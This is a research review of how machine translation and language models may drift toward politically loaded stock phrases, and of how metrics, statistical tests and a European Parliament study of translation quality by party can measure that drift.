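The difference matters because a model answering a question decides what to assert, whereas a translator is limited by the source. The experiments suggest that training text can raise a phrase's prior probability, but they do not show that the increase is enough to outweigh a poor fit with the source.

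These findings show phrase drift only if several other conditions hold. The model must have learned the stock phrase in the target language, so a Chinese slogan can affect English output only if the model has also learned an English version. The source must be neutral, and the model must repeatedly produce the stock phrase when a plain one is available. To attribute the drift to training data, researchers would also have to show that it increases when a model is trained on more of the text in question.

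Researchers could adapt the Llama experiment to test for phrase drift. Each copy of the model could translate the same neutral English sentences about Chinese politics into Chinese, and bilingual readers could count the official phrases that the English did not call for. If the copy trained on scripted news added more of these phrases than the copy trained on unscripted news about the same topics, that would be direct evidence of phrase drift. If the translations were the same, the training would have changed the model's answers but not its translations.

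### Translation systems compared with their own training data

An older experiment did test translation, but not for politically loaded wording. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three kinds of translation system on European Parliament proceedings, using about 1.47 million sentence pairs each for English–French and English–Spanish. They then had each system translate the source sentences from its own training data. This was the easiest possible test because the system had already seen a human version of every sentence.

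The machine output was less varied than the human text on all nine measures. In French, the 1,000 most common words made up 79.8% of the human text and 82% to 83% of the machine output. Words outside the top 2,000 fell from 13.6% to between 11% and 12%. Some rare forms nearly vanished. The feminine plural "présidentes" fell from eight occurrences to one or none, and the more common singular "présidente" fell from 1,490 to between 291 and 617, depending on the system.

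So these systems made common choices more common than in the training data, as phrase drift would require. Most of the changes were small, though, and counting single words is a poor way to detect stock phrases. "Illegal" and "immigrants" are ordinary words that become loaded only in combination. Less variety can also be an improvement. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that some specialised translations need consistency. A statute, for example, is usually better when it uses the same name for the same thing throughout.

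Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a large language model. It would be harder because most developers keep their training data private and most of that data is not paired with translations. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) extends the argument to language models, but it is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments. One of these found a sharp rise in words such as "delve" in medical abstracts after chatbots became public. That suggests models can spread words they use often, but it concerns writing in general, not translation.

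The 2021 figures may not apply to current models. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a finding by Kong and Macken that language models use a more varied vocabulary than specialised translation systems, although their output is still distinguishable from human writing. There is also evidence that language models translate too literally, which would work against phrase drift. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), expert translators found unnatural, overly literal wording in the output of every language model tested, for English–Chinese and German–English. The paper suggests that training on example translations teaches models to follow the source too closely. A model that does so would be more likely to write "persons who entered the country without authorisation" than "illegal immigrants".

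### Building lists of stock phrases

To count phrase drift in many languages, researchers need to know the stock phrases in each. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that could help, with 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. Li and colleagues listed state outlets, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled ones such as RT, and extracted every page from the outlets' websites in FineWeb, another public collection of web text for training models.

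State media accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, at least partly because Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites and leave out official wording that appears elsewhere.

The paper already includes a simple way to find words typical of Russian or Ukrainian outlets. Each word gets a log-odds score, roughly the logarithm of its odds of appearing in one country's text divided by its odds in the other's. A score near zero means that both use the word about equally, and a score far from zero means that it is typical of one side. In English-language articles about Crimea, for example, Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A translation that turned a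 neutral sentence about the events of 2014 into either wording would be a candidate for phrase drift. The score can't be used to determine whether "annexed" is loaded or simply accurate.

Turning this into usable lists would take some care:

- **Phrases.** The scores would have to cover sequences of words as well as single words.
- **Topics.** Russian outlets write more about the Bank of Russia, which makes its name distinctive but not loaded. Comparing articles on the same topic would remove many such cases, and people who know the country's politics would have to judge the rest.
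- **Original wording.** Li and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from the Russian and Ukrainian articles and put them into English. Those English versions may already contain phrase drift, so lists should come from the original articles.
- **Repeats.** Web crawlers often save the same page many times. Keeping one copy of each page cuts the dataset to 58 million articles. That version is better for finding an outlet's habits, while the full one is closer to what a model reads.

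### Other sources of stock phrases

State media is unlikely to be the main source of political stock phrases in English, because it accounts for 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in most of the web crawls. Li and colleagues note that its share of news alone would be a fairer measure, but they add that private outlets dominate the mainstream media in countries such as the United States. Parties, campaigns and activist groups have the same reason as governments to repeat their preferred wording, as the Republican memo on "illegal immigrant" shows.

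Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. They also studied public health messages about vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries and concluded that institutions other than state media can probably influence models too.

Their matching method would work just as well on party press releases or campaign groups' websites. It could show how common each group's wording is in the training data, but often not who introduced it. Once newspapers adopt a party's phrase, a model can learn it from thousands of articles with no connection to the party.

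## Measuring whether wording and stance survive

A list of stock phrases is useful only if somebody checks translations against it, and standard evaluations of translation systems don't include this check. Most rely on a general quality score. The best-known automatic scores are BLEU and COMET, and human graders usually use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). All three penalise unfaithful translations to some extent, but a single loaded phrase, such as "illegal immigrants" in the decree, can leave each score almost unchanged.

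### Three scores for one decree

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text, and doesn't use the source text. It calculates the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the translation is shorter than the reference.

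Suppose the reference translation of one article of the decree is "Persons who entered the country without authorisation shall report to the competent authority within thirty days of the publication of this decree." One system replaces "Persons who entered the country without authorisation" with "Illegal immigrants" and matches the rest of the reference exactly. Another writes "People who came into the country without permission must report to the competent authority within thirty days after this decree is published", which is neutral and means the same as the reference.

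| Translation | Words shared | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | Length factor | BLEU (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants shall report … | 15 of 17 | 14 of 16 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 0.75 | 65 |
| People who came into the country … | 14 of 22 | 10 of 21 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 19 | 1 | 41 |

The loaded translation scores far higher. BLEU counts "illegal" and "immigrants" only as two words missing from the reference, and penalizes them no more than "must" and "published". The loaded version loses more points for being short than for its wording.

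Evaluators normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which further dilutes the effect of a single phrase. If the decree had a hundred sentences like this one and the system matched the reference in the other 99, "illegal immigrants" would lower the score from 100 to 99.7.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to predict the rating a person would give. A related metric, CometKiwi, does not use the reference. COMET would probably penalise the neutral paraphrase less than BLEU does, because "permission" and "authorisation" have similar vectors. But "illegal immigrants" also appears in much the same contexts as longer descriptions of the same people, so its vector may be close to theirs. COMET can have learned to penalise politically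 loaded wording only if the people who rated its training translations did.

In MQM, an annotator highlights each error in the translation and records its severity and its category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A major error usually adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, so a lower total is better. One annotator might mark "illegal immigrants" as a major mistranslation and another as a minor terminology error, while a third might consider it normal English and mark nothing. Even if marked as a major error, it would add only 0.05 points to the per-sentence average for the hundred-sentence decree.

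The usual error scheme has no separate category for politically loaded wording. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025), which covers translation from English into Czech and German, lists mistranslation, awkward style and "creative reinterpretation" among the most frequent categories. A loaded phrase could arguably fall under any of these, so a researcher could not use the category totals to count such phrases.

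MQM is still the most useful of the three for this purpose, because each mark is attached to specific words that someone can reread. Researchers could also add a category for loaded wording. Al Sharou and Moorkens (2024), in *Transitude*, describe a project on refugees in Ireland that similarly extended the usual methods to record where machine translation distorts the intention or sentiment of social media posts.

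### Metrics that lean towards faithfulness

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* gives some grounds for optimism about automatic metrics. The researchers took MQM annotations from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition, split the marked errors into faithfulness errors and fluency errors, and ranked the competing systems on each. Across five datasets, one system was more faithful and the other more fluent in 26% to 33% of system pairs.

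A metric has to favour one quality over the other in those pairs. COMET matched the faithfulness ranking 67% of the time, BLEU 71%, the largest version of CometKiwi 78% and the overall MQM score 86%. The language model Gemma 3, which rated each translation by how probable it was as text, was the exception among the general-purpose tools, matching the ranking only 38% of the time.

A metric that favours faithfulness can still miss loaded wording. The study compares whole systems over many passages, and most of the difference in their faithfulness presumably comes from ordinary errors such as omissions and wrong meanings. A metric could therefore reproduce the study's faithfulness ranking even if politically loaded wording had no effect on its scores. The study also measures faithfulness by how few faithfulness errors annotators marked, so a system that writes "illegal immigrants" still counts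 as faithful if they did not mark the phrase as an error.

One result suggests that a metric can rank systems well without comparing the translation with its source. The researchers trained a metric on fluency errors alone and gave it only the translation. Where the faithfulness and fluency rankings agreed, it picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 90% for COMET and 74% for BLEU. Such a metric cannot detect phrase drift, because the English wording counts as drift only in relation to the Spanish.

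The competition also affects which metrics developers trust. The competing systems differ more in faithfulness than in fluency, which favours metrics that give more weight to faithfulness. When the researchers built artificial systems that varied in both qualities, the largest CometKiwi fell behind a more balanced metric that it had beaten on the original data. By the same logic, a metric that detects loaded wording gains nothing in the rankings if the competing systems hardly differ in how much of it they add.

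A researcher could easily test a metric directly by replacing one neutral phrase in a good translation with a loaded one and checking whether the score falls further than it does after a harmless change of synonym. The closest existing evidence concerns culture rather than politics. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports that standard metrics are misaligned with whether a translation conveys the cultural meaning of the source, and that systems failed to convey it in systematic ways even when their overall quality looked competitive.

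### Testing for a change of stance

In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) test whether translation preserves a text's stance instead of scoring its quality. They treat any systematic difference in stance between sources and translations as a distortion. To detect such differences, they adapted McNemar's test and the two-proportion Z-test. When they applied the tests to translations with artificially distorted stance, the results were sensitive to the strength of the distortion. They then evaluated twelve multilingual models, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

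That is a good reason not to assume that any one model is safe, but it is a strict standard. A model fails if it distorts stance in even one direction. It can also fail by chance. Across ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a perfect translator would fail at least one about 40% of the time, unless the researchers adjust the threshold for the number of tests.

Stance also differs from loading. "Illegal immigrants shall report to the competent authority" takes no more explicit a position than the neutral version, so a reader who labels stance could call both sentences neutral. The statistics carry over to phrase drift, however, if the labels record whether the wording is loaded. Here is an invented result for 200 passages:

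| | Neutral translation | Loaded translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral source** | 142 | 18 |
| **Loaded source** | 5 | 35 |

McNemar's test uses only the 23 passages whose label changed. If translation had no systematic effect on loading, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction. The test divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

(18 − 5)² / (18 + 5) = 169 / 23 ≈ 7.35

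This gives a p-value of about 0.007, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 times in 1,000. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 0.011, which leads to the same conclusion.

The two-proportion test compares the overall share of loaded passages, which rises from 40 of 200 (20%) in the sources to 53 of 200 (26.5%) in the translations. In its standard form it gives a p-value of about 0.12, which most researchers would not consider statistically significant. The test is weaker here because it ignores which translation belongs to which source. It is more suitable when the texts are not paired, such as when two systems have translated different speeches.

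### Changes that cancel out

Now suppose 12 passages go from neutral to loaded and 11 go from loaded to neutral. McNemar's statistic falls to 1/23, or about 0.04, and the p-value rises to about 0.83. The two-proportion test also shows no significant difference, because the number of loaded passages has grown by only one. Yet the translation has changed the loading of 23 passages, as many as before.

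Both tests measure the net change, so they cannot distinguish a system that rarely changes anything from one that makes many changes in opposite directions, even if those changes follow a clear pattern. For example, if the 12 passages that became loaded were all from decrees and the 11 that became neutral were all from campaign speeches, the system would be adding slogans to state texts and removing them from political ones. Tested separately, the decrees would give a statistic of 12 and the speeches one of 11, both with p-values of 0.001 or less.

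Researchers should report how many passages changed in each direction, and count changes separately by political direction. They should also run the test separately for each kind of text, topic and pair of languages. They need to choose these groups in advance, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find a pattern by chance.

### Mistakes in the labels

These tests also depend on a person or classifier labelling texts equally well in both languages. Suppose a system translates 200 neutral Spanish passages perfectly, but the classifier mistakenly labels 2% of neutral Spanish texts and 10% of neutral English texts as loaded. If the mistakes are independent, about 20 passages will seem to change from neutral to loaded and about 4 from loaded to neutral. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.001, even though no drift occurred.

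Classifiers perform differently across languages. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) measured how accurately existing tools recognised the sentiment of tweets before and after Google Translate put them into English. Median accuracy was 65% on the originals and 70% on the translations, so some of the changed labels were corrections. But accuracy fell for Portuguese, Russian, Slovenian and Swedish.

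*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) found no consistent shift in sentiment. It tested three specialised translation systems on TED talks and on stories from the news site Global Voices, in German, English, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese. Most translations changed the distribution of sentiment labels by a statistically significant amount, but the direction mostly differed between the two collections. Some of the sets had more than 300,000 lines, enough to make even a tiny shift statistically significant.

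This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the systems are not chat assistants and sentiment is a poor measure of politically loaded wording. The classifiers were also weak on political prose. The English one scored 0.96 out of 1 on social media posts but 0.55 on *New York Times* editorials. The Chinese one was trained largely on opinions about phones, cameras, laptops and cars. Such classifiers could miss a real shift in the wording of a decree.

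A more recent study, *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), reports much larger changes. It uses "label drift" for any change in a text's category after translation, whether or not a stock phrase caused it. Six systems, including Google Translate, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, translated English tweets into Bengali and Greek. People had already sorted the tweets by severity of depression or type of irony. Three language models labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers reviewed the ambiguous cases.

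When the prompt simply asked for a translation, tweets labelled "severe depression" kept their label 78% to 89% of the time, and those labelled "mild" 47% to 59%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation tends to make mild cases look more severe. They also asked the models to translate from the perspective of a person in the target country, which very slightly reduced agreement with the original labels. Native speakers noticed that this prompt could turn "I feel uneasy" into "this is driving me crazy", and "suicide" into "dark thoughts". The first change resembles phrase drift, though without political content, because it replaces a plain expression with a familiar, stronger one.

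The percentages probably exaggerate the effect of translation. The study does not report having the same three models label the original English tweets, so readers can't tell how often the models would have disagreed with the original annotators even without translation. In a leftover category called "other irony", no system preserved more than 4% of the labels in either language. Such low figures across all systems suggest that the labelling models interpreted the category differently from the original annotators.

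The same doubt applies to a further test on product reviews, whose results look especially relevant to phrase drift. Positive and negative reviews kept their labels about 90% to 96% of the time, but neutral ones only 40% to 48%. "Neutral" there meant three stars out of five. A three-star review can be full of praise and complaints, so it may not have looked neutral in English either.

*Myanmar XNLI* (2025) shows how to obtain the missing baseline. Its labels record whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four bilingual annotators relabelled samples of the original English and the Burmese translation. In English, they agreed with the original labels only 67% to 77% of the time, averaging 71%. Only the further drop in Burmese, which the researchers consider small, can be an effect of translation. A study of phrase drift needs the same comparison, with raters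 judging the original Spanish as well as the English translation.

### Similar meaning in a different tone

Some researchers compare the vectors of a text and its translation instead of using labels. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used it to compare English social media posts that express moral views with their Polish translations. The average similarity was 0.889, against about 0.30 for random pairs. The paper treats anything above 0.80 as strong equivalence.

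The average similarity of 0.889 is evidence against the idea that translation routinely garbles value-laden text. But when the researchers read the translations, one of the two common faults they found was a change of tone, where grammatically correct slang did not match the register of the English. Average similarity can evidently be high despite such changes, because two sentences about the same people doing the same thing will have similar vectors even if only one contains a slogan.

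*Is Textual Similarity Invariant under Machine Translation?*, whose abstract appears in Machine Translation Digest (2026), tests whether paragraphs of party manifestos that resemble each other in the original language still do so in English. This avoids comparing texts across languages. The study covers more than 2,800 manifestos in 28 languages, translated by the European Union's eTranslation service. Different models produce somewhat different similarities even for the original texts, so the study accepts changes after translation that are no larger than this disagreement.

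That is a sensible baseline, but consistent phrase drift could pass the test. If a system wrote "illegal immigrants" at every neutral mention of unauthorised entry, paragraphs on that subject would still resemble one another and differ from paragraphs about fishing quotas. Researchers who use translated manifestos to compare topics could accept this, but it would be a serious error for anyone comparing how parties talk about migrants.

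### A direct test of phrase drift

To measure phrase drift, researchers could pair each neutral Spanish passage with a version that differs only in using the loaded term, such as "inmigrantes ilegales" in place of "personas que ingresaron al país sin autorización". A system that writes "illegal immigrants" for 5% of the neutral passages and 95% of the loaded ones preserves the difference. If the rates are 60% and 95%, the system drifts toward the loaded phrase, and if they are 5% and 40%, it mainly softens the loaded passages. This design answers Pym's objection to studies that use only English text, because the researchers know what each source contained.

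Some of the passages should come from real decrees, preferably recent ones. A model may have memorized the official English version of an older decree during training, and its output would then reflect that text as well as how the model translates.

The researchers also need a list of neutral expressions, each with its loaded alternatives from every side of the dispute. They should complete it before they see any translations, or they may list only the phrases they happened to notice. Software can then search thousands of translations, but it will miss any loaded phrase not on the list, so people should read a random sample of the translations in which the software found nothing.

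A wider search could look for stock phrases of any kind. *Comparing Formulaic Language in Human and Machine Translation* (Bestgen, 2022) does this using statistics on how strongly words go together in a large body of target-language text. An earlier study of newspaper articles had found that machine translations contained more fixed sequences of common words than human translations, and fewer fixed sequences of rare words. Bestgen found the same pattern, though weaker, in parliamentary debates. The method detects familiar phrasing whether or not it is political, so people would still have to pick out the loaded phrases.

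Each system should translate every passage several times at its normal settings. If a phrase appears in 10% of translations, a single translation will miss it 90% of the time, while a set of ten will include it at least once about 65% of the time. Ten translations of one passage are evidence about only that passage, so the analysis should calculate a rate for each passage and then compare those rates. Translating each sentence both alone and within its full decree would also test whether legal context reduces drift, as the probability model predicts.

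Rewording a text in its original language can help show whether translation causes the change or whether the model does the same whenever it rewrites something. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies stereotypes in language models, compares each English test item with its translations and also with English rewordings. For the decree, the system could reword the neutral Spanish in Spanish. If "inmigrantes ilegales" appeared there about as often as "illegal immigrants" appeared in the English translations, the cause would probably be rewriting in general.

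Human translators provide another baseline, since they also replace unusual wording with familiar phrases. *PaliBench* (2026), a test of translation from the classical Buddhist language Pali, divides a machine translation's distance from three human versions by the distance between those versions. A ratio below 1 is within the usual range of human disagreement. For phrase drift, the baseline would be the share of neutral passages in which professional translators, working without machine help, used a loaded phrase. A system could match that share and still mislead readers, so the study should report the system's actual rate as well as its difference from the human rate.

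Such a comparison needs a fairly large sample. If translators drift in 5% of passages and a system in 10%, researchers would need about 430 separate passages from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Using the same passages for both could reduce that number.

Raters have to decide which phrases are loaded, and their own politics will influence their decisions. The panel should therefore include people of differing politics, and the study should report each group's ratings as well as the average. Raters should not know which system produced a translation, or whether a person wrote it. People who follow politics in the source country should rate the Spanish separately.

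### Two risky shortcuts

Bilingual raters are expensive, so researchers often use back-translation, in which a system translates a text into another language and then back. Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues do this with English texts and eight other languages in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, to measure how translation affects the performance of models that process the result. Back-translation lets researchers compare the original and final texts in the same language, but it cannot show which of the two steps caused a change.

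Suppose a system adds a slogan to 20 of 100 neutral texts when translating them into another language. When translating them back, it restores the neutral wording in 10 of those 20 and adds a slogan to 16 of the other 80. The final texts contain 26 slogans, but only 10 come from the first translation, and the other 10 errors from that step have disappeared. Using one system for both steps creates another problem. Hartung and colleagues found fewer significant differences between translations and back-translations in the Global Voices stories, and suggested that texts from the same model share vocabulary and style.

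The other shortcut is to have a language model judge the translations. A model trained on much the same text as the translator may also treat the stock phrase as normal English and fail to flag the error. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3 both to translate tweets and to label the translations, so any weakness in those models could have affected both steps. Sayeedi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach to bias in translation, combining fixed rules, a similarity filter and a language model. They also provide a dataset based on human evaluations of 1,439 translation-reference pairs.

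A model that agrees with people about ordinary translation errors may still be a poor judge of phrase drift. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared the errors that model judges and human experts marked in translated test questions. A similar comparison for political wording would have to include loaded phrases from several sides. If a judge flagged "illegal immigrants" but accepted "undocumented migrants", a system that used both equally often would appear to drift only to the right.

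## Parliamentary speeches compared by party

European Parliament debates provide much of the material needed to test for phrase drift: political speech, official human translations into many languages, and a record of each speaker's party. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025; published in conference proceedings in May 2026), Paul Lerner and François Yvon used these debates to test whether language models translate some parties better than others. They measured overall translation quality, not loaded wording, so their results are only indirect evidence about phrase drift.

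### A dataset in 21 languages

Lerner and Yvon started from LinkedEP, a collection of 191,921 speeches with details about each speaker. Many texts labelled as translations were copies of the original speech. Removing these left 37,799 speeches available in all 21 languages. They then matched the English sentences with their counterparts in the other 20 languages. They kept a sentence only if it corresponded to exactly one sentence in every language and if each translation's vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the English one. They discarded about 76% of the original material. The resulting dataset, 21-EuroParl, has 72,234 sentences, each in 21 languages, from 1,094 speakers in 27 countries.

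The filter removes sentences that the official translators split, merged or rendered freely. This makes the comparison cleaner but may hide part of the problem, because the removed sentences probably include a lot of unusual rhetoric, where a model would have the most room to substitute familiar phrases.

In the test, five open models translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and all five are small by current standards. Each model translated from every language into every other, for a total of 420 language pairs (21 × 20) and almost 10 million translations per model.

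The models translated each sentence without the rest of the speech, which should make drift more likely if the probability model is right. Each model also produced only one translation per sentence and language pair, so the results can't show whether a particular wording would recur.

### Combining scores across languages

Lerner and Yvon scored the translations with COMET and with sBLEU, which is BLEU calculated for each sentence. Neither score is comparable across languages. Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 40 on sBLEU into English but only about 15 into Estonian. Its Estonian was probably worse, but Estonian also uses one word where English often uses several, so one wrong ending lowers the score more. If the researchers had simply averaged the scores, the languages with the widest gaps between parties would have dominated the result.

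They used Borda counts instead, a method that comes from voting. For each language pair, the party with the lowest score gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to the best. The Borda count is a party's average number of points over all language pairs. Here is an invented example with three parties and two pairs:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| sBLEU, Spanish to English | 44 | 40 | 38 |
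| sBLEU, Spanish to Estonian | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| **Average sBLEU** | **28** | **27** | **25.5** |
| Points, Spanish to English | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points, Spanish to Estonian | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Borda count** | **1** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

Party A has the best average score because it leads in English, where the gaps between parties are wide. Party B has the best Borda count because it did reasonably well in both languages. With three parties, a model that favoured none of them would give each a Borda count of about 1.

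Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that the method ignores the size of each gap. A party that loses narrowly in every language pair gets a count of 0, the same as one that loses badly in all of them.

### Results by political group

The 2011 speeches come from seven political groups and from members who belonged to none. Counts can therefore range from 0 to 7, and a model without a consistent preference would give everyone about 3.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, with its average sBLEU into English to show the size of the gaps:

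| Group | Rough position | Borda count, sBLEU | Borda count, COMET | sBLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | radical left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.8 |
| Socialists and Democrats | centre left | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.6 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | greens and regionalists | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.9 |
| Liberals and Democrats | centre | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.1 |
| European People's Party | centre right | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.3 |
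| Conservatives and Reformists | right | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.1 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | Eurosceptic right | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.5 |
| Non-attached members | no group, many far right | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.8 |

The three largest groups (the Socialists, the Liberals and the People's Party) had the top three places for all five models on both scores. The radical left and the non-attached members were always in the bottom two on sBLEU. The two Llama models produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.98, so the larger one translated the parties no more evenly.

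Speeches from the centre left and centre right are both translated well, while the worst results are for the radical left and members outside the groups, so quality doesn't steadily rise or fall from left to right. The Greens are in the middle on sBLEU but near the bottom on COMET, where, with three of the five models, they scored below even the non-attached members. A chatbot's agreement with a party evidently doesn't guarantee a good translation of its speeches. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite early work in which ChatGPT's answers to German and Dutch voting-advice questionnaires matched the programmes of socialist and green parties.

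The Greens' result is also a reason to interpret the scores cautiously. Both counts come from the same translations, so something besides translation quality, such as subject matter, must affect at least one of the metrics.

The gaps are fairly small. Into English, less than two sBLEU points separate the best group from the worst. The gap is widest into German (3.7 points) and narrowest into Romanian (0.9). By comparison, the same model scores 48.7 from Romanian into English and 33.2 from Lithuanian into English. The order of the groups also changes with the target language. The radical left comes last in 14 of the 21 target languages, the non-attached members in five and the Conservatives in two. In Estonian, Finnish and Lithuanian, the non-attached members score higher than the People's Party.

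Differences between groups were statistically significant at the 1% level in 304 to 363 of the 420 language pairs on sBLEU, depending on the model, and in 403 to 419 on COMET. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. All 420 pairs use the same speeches, so a group whose sentences are hard to translate will tend to do badly in most of them. The smallest groups also had only a few dozen members, so a few who spoke often could shape a group's score.

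### Topic, original language and style

Lerner and Yvon controlled for topic and original language, one at a time, and made a rough check for leaked test data. They did not control for sentence length or rhetorical style.

The researchers used each speaker's parliamentary committee as a proxy for topic and tested whether party still explained some of the variation in scores after accounting for committee. It did in 255 to 331 language pairs on sBLEU and in at least 405 on COMET. Topic therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, but committee is a poor guide to what a speaker is talking about. The paper's sample sentence, "In Europe, we have freedom of the press", comes from a member of the transport committee. The party gap also varied significantly with committee in most language pairs, so no single figure for a party's disadvantage holds across topics.

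The original language of a speech matters because the groups draw their members from different countries. When the researchers controlled for it, party remained significant in at least 405 pairs on COMET, but on sBLEU the number fell to between 179 and 287. For Qwen3-4B, party was significant in 331 pairs with the topic control but in 179, less than half the total, with the language control. Some of the apparent party effect on sBLEU may therefore come from the languages members speak.

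A related problem is that most of the texts are translations. A speech has one original version and 20 official translations, some of which may have been made via a third language. Of the 420 language pairs for any sentence, 20 have the original speech as the source and another 20 have it as the reference. In the other 380, both the source and the reference are translations. Lerner and Yvon repeated the analysis without the pairs in which the reference is the original speech, and the results held, but in 95% of the pairs they kept, both texts are translations. If human translators standardise unusual wording, as Toury argued, they may have toned down an outsider's language before the model received it.

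Sentence length could matter too, since one wrong word lowers a short sentence's sBLEU far more than a long one's. In their 2026 follow-up, Lerner and Yvon found that text length differed greatly between parties in two other collections, one of party programmes and one of national parliamentary debates. They corrected for this by sampling texts so that every party had a similar spread of lengths. They did not do this for the European Parliament speeches, so it is unclear which groups score higher or lower because of length.

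Style may be the most plausible of the untested explanations. Large groups provide many of the people who present reports and thank colleagues for them, in sentences that any model can translate. Outsiders may use more sarcasm, insults and national allusions. Koslowsky, in a dissertation on about 160,000 speeches given in the Parliament between 2015 and mid-2025, found that party labels explain only a small share of the variation in speech, which is some evidence against a big difference in style. Still, a two-point gap in translation scores doesn't require a big difference.

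### Leaked test data

Anyone can download the debates in 21 languages as the *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011*, which Philipp Koehn described in a 2005 paper. Models may therefore have been trained on the 2011 test sentences and their official translations.

Test sentences that leak into training data can inflate a model's scores. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added test sentences to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on sources together with their translations raised the larger model's BLEU scores by up to 30 points. Training on only the sources or only the translations had a smaller and less consistent effect.

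A further risk of a dataset with many parallel languages is that a model that has memorised translations in some language pairs can also score higher in others. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a different test set in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*. They trained a Llama model on test sentences paired only with English until it had memorised many of them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points in most of the language pairs it had not been trained on, because it could recall a memorised translation when given the sentence in another language.

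Lerner and Yvon left out two translation models known to have trained on the proceedings. They also report that only 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations matched the reference exactly, which makes wholesale copying unlikely, although a model could reproduce half a memorised sentence without an exact match. The translation scores are more reassuring. Tan and colleagues treat a BLEU score of around 80 with a COMET score of 0.9 as a sign of memorisation, and a BLEU score of around 40 with the same COMET score as ordinary competence. Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.7 BLEU and 0.91 COMET from Romanian into English, one of its strongest pairs.

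Leakage would also have to help some groups more than others to explain the party gap, and the public corpus contains speeches from all of them. Leakage might do this if the large groups repeat more standard sentences, since Kocyigit and colleagues found that scores rose further when the model had seen paired examples more often. Changing the names in each sentence would be a better check. Tan and colleagues found that replacing every name lowered BLEU scores by 10 to 20 points for a model known to have trained on the test data. An uncontaminated model lost about 10 points, partly because the reference still contained the old names, so only a drop of more than about 10 points would suggest memorisation.

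### What a lower score can mean

Suppose the official translation of a speech by a non-attached member reads "We reject the diktat of Brussels." One model writes "decision" instead of "diktat", which replaces an outsider's term with a mainstream one. Another writes "dictation", which is a mistake. A third writes "dictates", which is a reasonable translation. Each sentence differs from the reference by one word in the same place, so sBLEU gives all three the same score. COMET might score them differently, but it also returns a single number, which doesn't show what went wrong.

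The results fit the idea that models pull outsiders' wording towards mainstream phrases. The 2026 follow-up adds some support, since groups whose speeches the models assigned lower probability also tended to get worse translations. But the models may simply make more mistakes with unfamiliar text. In Yang and Han's *Demographics and Democracy*, models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament less accurately for far-left and far-right groups than for centrist ones. That result did not rely on translation scores, so it suggests that models have a more general difficulty with outsiders, although outsiders' votes may also be harder to predict.

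The translation data includes some ordinary failures. From Greek into Czech, Llama-3.1-70B had a COMET score of 67.5 out of 100, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 89.7, a gap that a bias toward mainstream politics can hardly explain.

Even if models do normalise outsiders' language, much of the effect would be softening rather than phrase drift. Phrase drift could even raise a score, because the metric would count a match if the official translator and the model both turned a neutral expression into the same stock phrase.

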